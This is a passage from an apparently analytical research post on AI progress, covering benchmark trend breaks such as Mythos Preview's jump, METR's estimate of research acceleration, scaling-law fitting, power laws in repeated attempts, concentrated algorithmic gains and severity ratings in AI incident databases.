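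Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its eight best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was 1.0 point above the line, within the normal range of error.

Opus 4.7 returned to the trend, but it belongs to an existing class of models that is less capable than Mythos Preview's new class. The result suggests that whatever produced the jump had not yet improved Anthropic's other models. The jump still matters to someone worried about the most dangerous model in existence, because Mythos Preview is the more capable of the two.

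The model is also missing from Epoch AI's list of records, so the test above could not detect it. If it had scored as high as Fable 5, a related model that Anthropic released two months later, it would have beaten the previous record by 3.9 points and been about two and a half months ahead of Epoch AI's trend. That is a large gain, but smaller than two already in the series. GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 would no longer count as records, since neither would have beaten it.

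The jump was larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Because the intervals overlap, it is not certain that Mythos Preview made the larger jump.

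Some critics had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. According to Epoch AI, some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and many of the original benchmarks were too easy to separate the later version from GPT-5.5. The gap became visible only on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Benchmarks can hide a jump in capability when scores are near the ceiling, and harsh scoring rules can create an apparent one.

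The practical effect is harder to measure. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for finding flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. In curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, Mythos Preview found a single minor vulnerability.

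### One jump or a steeper slope

A model far above the trend can have two very different meanings. Suppose that capability rises by b points a year until time T. Afterwards, it is

old trend + J + c·(t − T),

where J is a single jump and c is the change in the annual rate. If c is zero, later models stay J points above the old line. If c is positive, the gap keeps growing, and after a few years the change of slope matters far more than the jump. One model cannot distinguish the two.

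Anthropic's estimate of how much its progress sped up depends on when the trend changed. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.9) if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a factor of 4.3) if it came with Opus 4.6. The second estimate assumes that no jump occurred and is based on two months of progress, so it treats most of Mythos Preview's lead as a lasting increase in the rate.

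There is a longer record for the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and tested how well each predicted later data. Three measures showed an acceleration, namely the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index. On these, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. The change included both a jump and a slope two to three times as steep.

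We can separate the initial jump from the effect of the steeper slope using the trend lines in Epoch AI's September table. On the day o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year. By June 2026 the gap was 18.2 points, so the steeper slope had added 13.5 points, almost three times as much as the jump.

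This comparison has to extend the old line far beyond its data, because Epoch AI classes every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the break may not have been sharp. Epoch AI's post on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its earlier method for detecting acceleration assumed a single breakpoint, though real accelerations might be more continuous.

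On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for these conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. The acceleration may therefore be smaller in fields where success is harder to verify.

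A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't check which one is right.

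dprkay used an AI model to redraw METR's published graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos Preview with no change of slope did not fit, which supports METR. A jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fit quite well. With the change of slope delayed by ten weeks, to allow time for the new model to speed up research, the factor was 1.69. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the rest improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points for the Mythos line. Both rates cannot continue for long, because the weaker models would overtake the stronger ones. dprkay suspects that the weaker models were partly catching up by learning from the outputs of Mythos, and admits that the whole pattern could be noise.

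These graphs most plausibly show a jump followed by a moderately faster rate. The two estimates of the rate, 1.6 and 2 times, are well within METR's interval, so dprkay and METR disagree less than they appear to.

The newest public scores are also consistent with an acceleration, but do not prove one. Epoch AI's September trend implied a top score of about 168 for reasoning models when Fable 5.2 came out. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is about 6 points above the trend line, or five months ahead of it, and at the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90 percent prediction interval. No earlier record in the series was more than 2.2 points from the line. Some of Fable 5.2's lead may come from the revisions that also raised the scores of Astra and Fable 5.1 by 2 or 3 points. Bogaart and colleagues call the result "just one data point", although GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index later that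 month.

If the next few records stay about 6 points above the old line, Fable 5.2 was part of a jump. If the rate has doubled, the best models should be about 20 points above that line a year after Fable 5.2. That gap is large compared with the usual scatter, so a year of new models should be enough to distinguish a jump from a doubled rate, provided the scale does not change.

### An audit of the evidence

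That proviso is serious. Costa set out to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, but found the public data inadequate for this and audited them instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the 35 systems with publicly available weights has a METR horizon in the sample, and most of the closed ones have no compute estimate. Analysts therefore can't use these data to tell whether a jump in capability came from a jump in computing power.

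A change in the tests can also look like a change in the rate of progress. METR's horizons rise faster on the newer version of its tasks, so joining the two series without adjustment could create an apparent acceleration of about 21 percent (95 percent interval, 2 to 39 percent). Costa's comparison includes only seven systems measured on both versions, so it would reliably detect only distortions of about 25 percent or more. Detecting a 10 percent distortion would take about 31 systems.

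The quantitative results in the audit come from 16 sources, but METR's share is so large that they carry only about as much independent information as 1.85 equally represented sources. METR itself warns that AI R&D-relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Costa's audit, which does not rule out forecasting, recommends that whenever researchers revise a benchmark, they run a planned set of models on both the old and new versions. These models should span the full range of earlier scores. To study jumps, the set should also include models from just before and just after each suspected jump. Analysts could then check whether a gain such as Fable 5.2's is the same size on both versions.

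## Returns to computing power

Public data rarely include the computing power behind each capability record, so the best evidence about returns to compute comes from experiments. Researchers train a series of models of increasing size and plot the loss against the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The points usually lie close to a power law,

L = E + A·C^(−b),

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and b are constants. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model becomes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss.

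On such a curve, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. With b = 0.05, each increase removes about 11 percent of the remaining reducible loss. If the reducible loss starts at 1, the first three increases remove 0.109, 0.097 and 0.086.

Estimates of b vary. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 for small transformers. The best-known fit, which DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, implies 0.154. The two studies used different text and divided it into tokens (words or fragments of words) differently, which affects the exponent.

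| Exponent b | Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | about 1 million times |
| 0.093 | 19% | about 1,700 times |
| 0.154 | 30% | about 90 times |

### Testing the curve

When b is small, a power law is very hard to distinguish from a logarithmic curve, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes the same amount of loss. If b = 0.05 and a logarithmic curve matches the reducible loss at both ends of a hundredfold range of compute, the curve is less than 1 percent off in the middle. Over a range of ten orders of magnitude, it is 17 percent off in the middle. A logarithmic curve can only be an approximation, because it would eventually predict a negative loss.

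The value of E matters even more when analysts extrapolate. Gundlach and colleagues' curve for the modern transformer, with E = 1.9, gives a loss of 4.70 at 10^16 operations and 4.16 at 10^17. A curve without E can match both points exactly with b = 0.053. The two curves still nearly agree at 10^18 operations, where the original gives 3.73 and the one without E gives 3.68. At 10^22, the original gives 2.68 and the other gives 2.26. On the original curve, reaching 2.26 would take almost 4,000 times as much compute as reaching 2.68.

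In *Chinchilla scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla formula to data reconstructed from the original paper's plots. They estimated E, the irreducible loss, at about 1.8, compared with 1.69 in the original. For a model with a loss of 2.0, this cuts the reducible loss from 0.31 to 0.20. They also found that the published confidence intervals were far too narrow. Such precision would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the original team probably ran fewer than 500.

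Forecasts from these curves can be inaccurate even though the curves fit the data closely. Gundlach and colleagues report an R² of at least 0.98 for every curve and a margin of error of at most 0.001 for every exponent, but many of their data points come from the same training runs and so are not independent. The researchers expect larger errors from the choice of training settings, the value of E and the data. They also extrapolate from small experiments to the budgets of 2023, which are about five orders of magnitude larger. When they changed the difference between two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while holding the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, the estimated efficiency gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, compared with 3,360 originally.

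Another alternative to a simple power law is a broken power law, in which the exponent changes at some level of compute. Its extra parameters let it fit past data at least as well, so comparing the two on the fitted data doesn't show which is right. A better test is to fit both to the smaller models and see which predicts the largest ones better, as Epoch AI did with its trends over time. This test cannot detect a break at a level of compute beyond that of the largest model.

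Other researchers can repeat these checks only if they know how the original team fitted the curve. In *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling. Forty-five of them used a power law, but most left out details needed to reproduce the result. A full account would give the range of compute, the method of choosing E, the fitting algorithm and its starting values, and any excluded runs.

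### From loss to test scores

Most people care more about what a model can do than how well it predicts text. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple found that the negative logarithm of accuracy on several tests follows a power law in training compute. Under such a law, accuracy can rise almost in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. For example, if the negative logarithm of accuracy falls by 30 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, accuracy rises from 10 percent to 20, 32, 45, 58 and 68 percent, gaining 10 to 13 points each time.

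A company that plotted these scores could reasonably say that they improve in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) similarly reports "long, log-linear performance improvement" from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This pattern fits either a power law or a logarithmic curve, and both predict gradual progress.

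The relationship between loss and capability breaks down when developers change how they train models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. The loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, compares the loss with Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Japanese summary oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures for four OpenAI models:

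| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but only the third-highest capability score. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but score 130, 133 and 140.

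No single curve of capability against pretraining compute can describe all of these models. Separate curves might still hold for pretraining, for reinforcement learning and for the compute a model uses while answering, but testing them would require data on each kind of compute. Epoch AI notes that developers expanded reinforcement learning and the compute used while answering over the same few months, around the time capabilities accelerated, so it is hard to separate their effects using trends in scores.

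### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models released since GPT-3.5 and one unreleased model. The company measured them on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 0.90 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is 41 percent.

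Cotra and Denain of METR found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. From a starting loss of 0.90, a year at the old rate would raise the typical probability from 41 to 42 percent, while a year at the new rate would raise it to 48 percent. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the loss changed little over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The loss then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

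We can work out what a fixed power law would require. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the loss falls at a rate of

b·ln(g)·(L − E).

For loss to fall seven times as fast from the same starting point, ln(g) must therefore be seven times as large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had grown at that rate before 2026, it would have had to grow almost 20,000-fold a year afterwards, which is impossible with chips alone.

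OpenAI's pretraining compute may have grown much more slowly than that before 2026. The table shows how much effective compute would have to grow in a year of each period under a fixed power law, starting from a loss of 0.90. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. OpenAI has not published b or E for its models, so the values are assumptions.

| Assumed b | Assumed E | Annual growth at the old rate | Annual growth at the new rate |
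|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 1.2-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.3-fold | 6.7-fold |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 140-fold |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.1-fold | about 20,000-fold |

The first two rows require nothing extraordinary, but the last two would need enormous improvements in efficiency. The published losses therefore neither refute nor support a fixed power law. As Raschka points out, the same graph plotted against training compute would help.

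gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that would fit the first two rows. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem in early 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated research and use computing power that had become available in the meantime. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up this backlog. If AI systems have permanently sped up research, the steep decline should continue. The faster period has lasted less than a year, so it is too early to tell.

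Better training methods have the same effect on the loss as more compute. The start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one fiftieth of the compute. With b = 0.10, a fiftyfold gain in efficiency removes 32 percent of the reducible loss without additional compute.

A scaling law with constant values of A, b and E describes one training method. A record that covers several years includes a series of methods, each with its own curve. Progress can therefore speed up suddenly even if every curve is a smooth power law, and data on compute alone would not predict when.

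The measurements have weaknesses too. *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer on average, an equally good model would have a loss about 0.045 higher, equal to two years of progress at the old rate. This could have hidden some progress in the slow period, but it would not explain the fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. *Don't Worry About the Vase* considers this possible but unlikely, and adds that OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out data is small.

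### How repeated attempts produce a power law

Heavy-tailed distributions matter for one kind of return to compute. Developers can spend more compute on a problem by letting a model try it many times and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Earlier experiments had found that the average failure rate on a set of problems falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is puzzling, because the failure rate on any single problem should fall exponentially.

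Let p be the chance that the model solves a particular problem in one attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, or about e^(−pk) when p is small. Let f(p) be the density of success rates across the problems. The average failure rate is then

F(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

After many attempts, the model has solved nearly all the easier problems, and only those with p close to zero still contribute. Suppose that f(p) is approximately c·p^(b−1) near zero. Substituting u = pk gives

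F(k) ≈ c ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−pk) dp = c·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where the gamma function Γ(b) is a constant. The average follows a power law even though each problem follows an exponential. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. Under mild conditions, the average can follow a power law only if success rates pile up near zero in this way. They state both results for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost equal to the failure rate when failures are rare.

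The simplest case is a benchmark whose problems have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), so 9 percent of problems remain unsolved after 10 attempts and 1 percent after 100. If every problem instead had a success rate of one half, only 0.1 percent would remain unsolved after 10 attempts, and practically none after 100.

F(k) is also the chance that a randomly chosen problem needs more than k attempts, so the number of attempts needed has a power-law distribution with tail exponent b. In the evenly spread case b is 1, so the mean number of attempts is infinite, even though the model solves half the problems on its first try. The average number of attempts a problem takes, which is the reciprocal of its success rate, has the heavy tail. Schaeffer and colleagues instead call the distribution of success rates heavy-tailed,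 although a success rate cannot exceed 1.

The researchers tested the explanation on data from Pythia, a family of small language models, attempting 128 competition mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average failure rate across problems followed a power law. The distribution of single-attempt success rates had the shape near zero that the theory requires.

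This result suggests a better way to forecast the curve. If a model fails all 1,000 attempts at a problem, its success rate on that problem is probably below about 1 in 1,000, but we can't measure it exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues count the problems whose success rates are too low to measure, choose a distribution that puts the same share of problems in that range, and calculate the exponent from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes.

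The power law cannot continue forever on a finite benchmark. If the model has some chance of solving every problem, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially. If one of 128 problems is impossible for the model, the failure rate levels off at 0.8 percent.

In this case the heavy tail consists of very hard problems, so it slows progress rather than producing giant gains from compute. Each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the failure rate by the same factor, and a smaller exponent b makes that reduction smaller. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the number of unsolved problems.

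### Whether a few innovations supplied most of the gains

The efficiency gains from innovations in training could also be heavy-tailed. Gundlach and colleagues measure an innovation by how much it reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular changes.

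They first replaced individual components of a small transformer with older versions. Most of the newer components saved less than half of the compute. All the tested changes since the LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before the transformer, together gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The loss fell faster with compute for the transformer (b = 0.093) than for the LSTM (b = 0.067), so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extrapolating to the largest training budgets of 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. Efficiency gains multiply, so their shares of the total add up only when calculated from logarithms.

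| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes combined | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress was extremely concentrated. Whether this is evidence of a tail heavier than an exponential depends on how finely we divide the innovations. The list contains about eight if we count each type of component once. If their logarithmic gains came from an exponential distribution, the chance that the largest would supply at least 72 percent of the total is 8 × 0.28^7, or about 1 in 1,000. If we instead treat the three rows of the table as three events, the chance is 23 percent.

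The result also depends heavily on the transformer. Among the other seven innovations, the largest share is 58 percent, and a share that large would occur about 4 percent of the time under an exponential distribution. The transformer could also count as several innovations, since it combined many design changes. The list is a selection of well-known successes, and eight events are far too few to estimate a tail exponent. The concentration is still more reliable than the total. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents, the total changed enormously, but the transformer and the Chinchilla rule always supplied most of it.

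Results differ for other periods and other kinds of innovation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold, measured by scores on ten fairly easy tests. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data, and Patel and Han's comparison begins after the transformer was introduced. Both groups found modest gains from changes to the transformer itself.

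Patel and Han caution that efficiency may be the wrong measure for many of these changes. Some innovations made more compute usable, mainly by preventing large training runs from failing or running out of memory, so their value does not show up as an efficiency gain in small experiments. A list of efficiency gains can therefore omit some of the most important innovations and misrepresent how unequal their effects were.

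Progress can be gradual even when a few innovations account for most of the gains. The two exponents imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as C^0.28, so it almost doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at about 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer was invented, and much of the later gain came gradually as budgets grew. They also show that measured progress depends heavily on the reference model. One sequence of models improves in efficiency by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but relative to a standard transformer it does not improve after an initial doubling.

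## Harms recorded in AI incident databases

Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents that could show whether a small number of incidents cause most of the harm. However, few entries give a dollar loss or death count. Many have only a severity grade, and in MIT's AI Incident Tracker a language model assigns the grades.

### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly from the news, that editors sort into incidents. According to Paeth and colleagues, its definition of an incident covers alleged "near harm" as well as harm, so a driverless car that runs a red light without hitting anyone counts. The database had just over 750 incidents in 2024. It added incidents numbered 1471 to 1618 in May, June and July 2026 (AI Incident Database, 2026).

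The OECD runs a monitor that indexes similar reports by different methods. It distinguishes incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could have. In a third collection, AIAAIC, human annotators record which groups an incident harmed and how. *AI Harmonics* (2025) notes that AIAAIC has no severity levels, so researchers have to devise their own.

A study of harm needs to separate near misses, which caused no harm, from other incidents. *Whose Risks Count?*, which pools all three databases, keeps a record only if harm occurred and an AI system was part of the cause.

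The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and classifies them by cause, type of risk and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the current total as 1,600 incidents.

### Who assigns the severity grades

Human experts have graded only a small part of the AI Incident Database. Annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, coded about 100 incidents, with two people working independently on each. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* lists 46 as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, 6 as severe and 16 as unclear. These grades include near misses as well as actual harm, so an incident is severe if it killed a few people or almost did.

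*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), by the tracker's creator, describes how a language model grades the rest. The model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. It then rates each harm in a separate step, without seeing the reporters' commentary, because the commentary had caused errors. In spot-checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20 percent of incidents, and by much more for a few. Errors were more common for qualitative harms, such as damage to democratic norms, than for harms measured in numbers.

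This error rate does not apply directly to the current data, because it was measured when the scale ran from 0 to 10. Two months later, the AI Incident Tracker (2025) switched to a scale of 1 to 5 and reclassified every incident.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a newer check in which two experts independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts then settled their differences, and several language models matched this consensus at least as well as the experts had first matched each other. This is a low standard because the experts' initial agreement was weak. A consensus is also easier to match than one person's first ratings, because discussion removes some individual errors. With only ten incidents, the pilot provides little evidence about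 the highest ratings, which matter most for testing whether harms are heavy-tailed. MIT plans a larger study and a full reclassification.

### Financial harm in the June 2026 data

Giudici and colleagues analysed the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5. They do not list the other counts, but we can narrow them down from the severity score they calculate for each type of harm. With six possible ratings from 0 to 5, the score works out as

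score = (2 × mean rating + 1)/12.

Environmental damage scores 0.2499, almost exactly the 0.25 it would score if every incident had a rating of 1. This fits the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page, where only one incident has a direct environmental rating above 1, and suggests that very few incidents have a rating of 0.

Direct financial harm scores 0.3063, so its mean rating is 1.34. If hardly any incidents have a financial rating of 0, about 320 have a rating of 2, 3 or 4, and the number rated 3 plus twice the number rated 4 is about 150. The table combines these limits with dollar bands from a related MIT survey, in which Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts how likely each level of harm was (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). MIT FutureTech publishes the full scale.

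| Rating | Direct loss on the survey's scale | Incidents in the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below $10,000 | 1,166 |
| 2 | $10,000 to $1 million | about 170 to 245 |
| 3 | $1 million to $100 million | at most about 150 |
| 4 | $100 million to $10 billion | at most about 75 |
| 5 | above $100 billion | 10 |

The survey's bands leave a gap between 4 and 5, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither. Saeri and colleagues explain that the top band originally started at $10 billion. They raised the threshold after a pilot, partly because estimates of annual cybercrime damage already exceeded that figure. Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* closes the gap by extending the fourth band to $100 billion.

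The survey adapted its scale from CSET's framework and an earlier scale by Mylius, so we infer that the tracker's own top band probably starts at $10 billion.

### How to fit a tail to bands

If a band has known bounds l and u, the chance that a loss falls within it under a power law that starts at x_min is

(l/x_min)^(−a) − (u/x_min)^(−a).

The top band has no upper limit, so only the first term remains. The maximum likelihood estimate of a is the value that maximizes the sum, over all bands, of the number of incidents in the band times the logarithm of the band's probability.

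The fit has to exclude incidents rated 1. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that this rating includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, and a power law cannot describe losses of zero. The threshold is therefore $10,000, which leaves about 330 incidents.

If the top band starts at $10 billion, each band begins at 100 times the level of the one below, and the calculation becomes simple. Under a power law, a loss that reaches one band has the same chance r of reaching the next, whichever band it is in, and r = 100^(−a). An incident rated 3 has moved up one band from the threshold, an incident rated 4 has moved up two, and an incident rated 5 has moved up three. Those rated 3 and 4 account for about 150 moves and the ten rated 5 for another 30, which makes 180. The other possible outcome is to stop in a band below the top, which happened about 320 times. So

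r = 180/(180 + 320) = 0.36, and a = −log₁₀(0.36)/2 = 0.22.

The standard error is about 0.013. We don't need to know how many incidents are rated 3 and how many are rated 4, because the mean rating fixes the number of moves. If the top band starts at $100 billion and the fourth band extends to meet it, the exponent depends slightly on this split and is between 0.21 and 0.22.

Grouping losses into bands reduces precision only slightly when the tail is this heavy, but more when it is lighter. With a true exponent of 1, only one loss in 100 would fall above the lowest of these bands, and the standard error would be about 2.2 times as large as with exact losses. Using bands that each span a factor of ten would reduce that ratio to about 1.2.

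Bands also limit what an analyst can test, because four bands give only three independent proportions. Estimating a power law's exponent uses one of them and fitting a lognormal uses two, so little remains to check either fit. Even these tests would require the exact number of incidents in each band.

### Why the estimate is not believable

A tail exponent of 0.22 implies that the mean is infinite and that the largest of 330 losses would typically be about $2 quadrillion, many times the world's annual output.

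On the survey's scale, each of the ten incidents at the top cost more than $100 billion. That is hard to believe, because ten AI incidents of that size would be among the most famous economic events of the century. Trout and colleagues put the American losses from the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 at roughly $150 billion in today's money, and those from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, at tens of billions. By contrast, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites a scam that cost $25.6 million as a high-profile case.

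If all of those ten belonged in the second band, the exponent would rise only to 0.25. The low estimate comes mainly from the middle of the scale, where between 85 and 160 incidents are rated 3 or higher. With an exponent of 1, only about three of the 330 losses would have reached $1 million.

The exponent would be 1 if the losses in each grade were 2.8 times those in the grade below, instead of 100 times. This suggests the model may be using the grades as relative descriptions rather than dollar bands. It may also have counted a fall in a company's share price, or the total for a whole category of fraud, as the direct loss from one incident. Selective reporting of large losses would also lower the observed exponent, even if every rating were correct.

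Someone could settle this by reading the reports for every incident with a financial rating of 3 or more (at most about 160 incidents) and recording each loss in dollars and whether it was direct. Until then, the 0.22 is evidence only about the ratings, not about financial harm.

### A concentration index is not a tail test

Giudici and colleagues measured concentration with a version of the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality, and did not fit a tail. They chose this approach to compare types of harm without assuming how far apart the grades are. The tracker rates every incident's direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the model infers from the description. For each type of harm, Giudici and colleagues counted the incidents at each grade for all three ratings, then calculated how unevenly the incidents were spread across the five grades. The index is based on the Lorenz zonoid,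 which extends the Lorenz curve of income shares to several dimensions.

Environmental damage was the most concentrated, with an index of 0.461, followed by damage to infrastructure (0.459) and to property (0.450). Malicious content was the least concentrated, at 0.359. The paper suggests that the most concentrated categories may deserve closer attention when organisations set priorities.

The index is high for environmental damage because almost every incident has the lowest rating. If all incidents had the same rating, the index would be 0.462, whether that rating was 1 or 5. Malicious content has a low index because its incidents are spread over more grades, even though it has the highest average rating for direct harm. A planner who used the index to set priorities could therefore put the least harmful category first. Giudici and colleagues warn that a higher value does not by itself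 mean greater severity.

Even a Gini index calculated from exact dollar losses would not show whether a tail is heavy. The index is 1/(2a − 1) for a power law, which is 0.33 when a = 2, and always 0.5 for an exponential distribution. The exponential has the higher index despite its lighter tail because the index depends on all the losses, not only the largest. A lognormal with σ = 0.61 has the same index as that power law but a lighter tail.

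### Incidents with real numbers

Deaths and financial losses are the best measures of harm for fitting a distribution. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* notes that data on tangible harms are more consistent and less noisy than data on intangible ones. However, few figures on deaths or financial losses are available.

| Harm | What is on record | Sizes available for a fit |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | A yes-or-no field for the 100 incidents that CSET coded | At most 8, after someone adds the death tolls |
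| Financial cost | 12 of the same incidents involve financial harm, and a separate field gives the cost if known | Probably 12 or fewer |
| Driverless-car injuries | Three incidents graded "Substantial" in the public-health study of AI incidents | At most 3, after someone adds the injury counts |
| Fraud | One scam of $25.6 million | 1 |
| Lawsuits | About 800 AI-related suits by American consumers in 2025 | None without the settlement amounts |

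None of these comes close to the 50 events that Clauset and colleagues suggest. The severity bands for physical harm are also too wide to help much. On the survey's scale, a rating of 4 covers about 100 to 1 million deaths. The tracker gives that rating to a 2018 incident that harmed the passengers and crew of an aeroplane, and a reader couldn't tell from the rating alone whether hundreds or hundreds of thousands of people died.

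Driverless cars may eventually provide the most events, but they are a poor guide to other AI harms. The harm from a single crash is limited by the number of people in and around the vehicles. If one software fault caused crashes across a fleet, the total harm could be much larger, but analysts would see this only if they grouped crashes by cause.

A more promising approach is to extract numbers from the existing reports. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to do this, to estimate a lower bound on the harm. For injuries from autonomous vehicles, the model's agreement with human raters averaged 0.69, and the humans' agreement with one another averaged 0.56, on a scale like that of MIT's pilot. These averages come from too few pairs of raters to conclude that the model is better than the humans, but the agreement is encouraging. The tracker's data also include fields for the number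 of people affected, which could be used to measure size once somebody has checked them.

No one appears to have published a tail fit for the harm from AI incidents, whether measured in dollars, deaths or any other unit. The closest is the power law in *RiskNet*, which describes the number of news reports per incident.

### Are the tails getting thicker?

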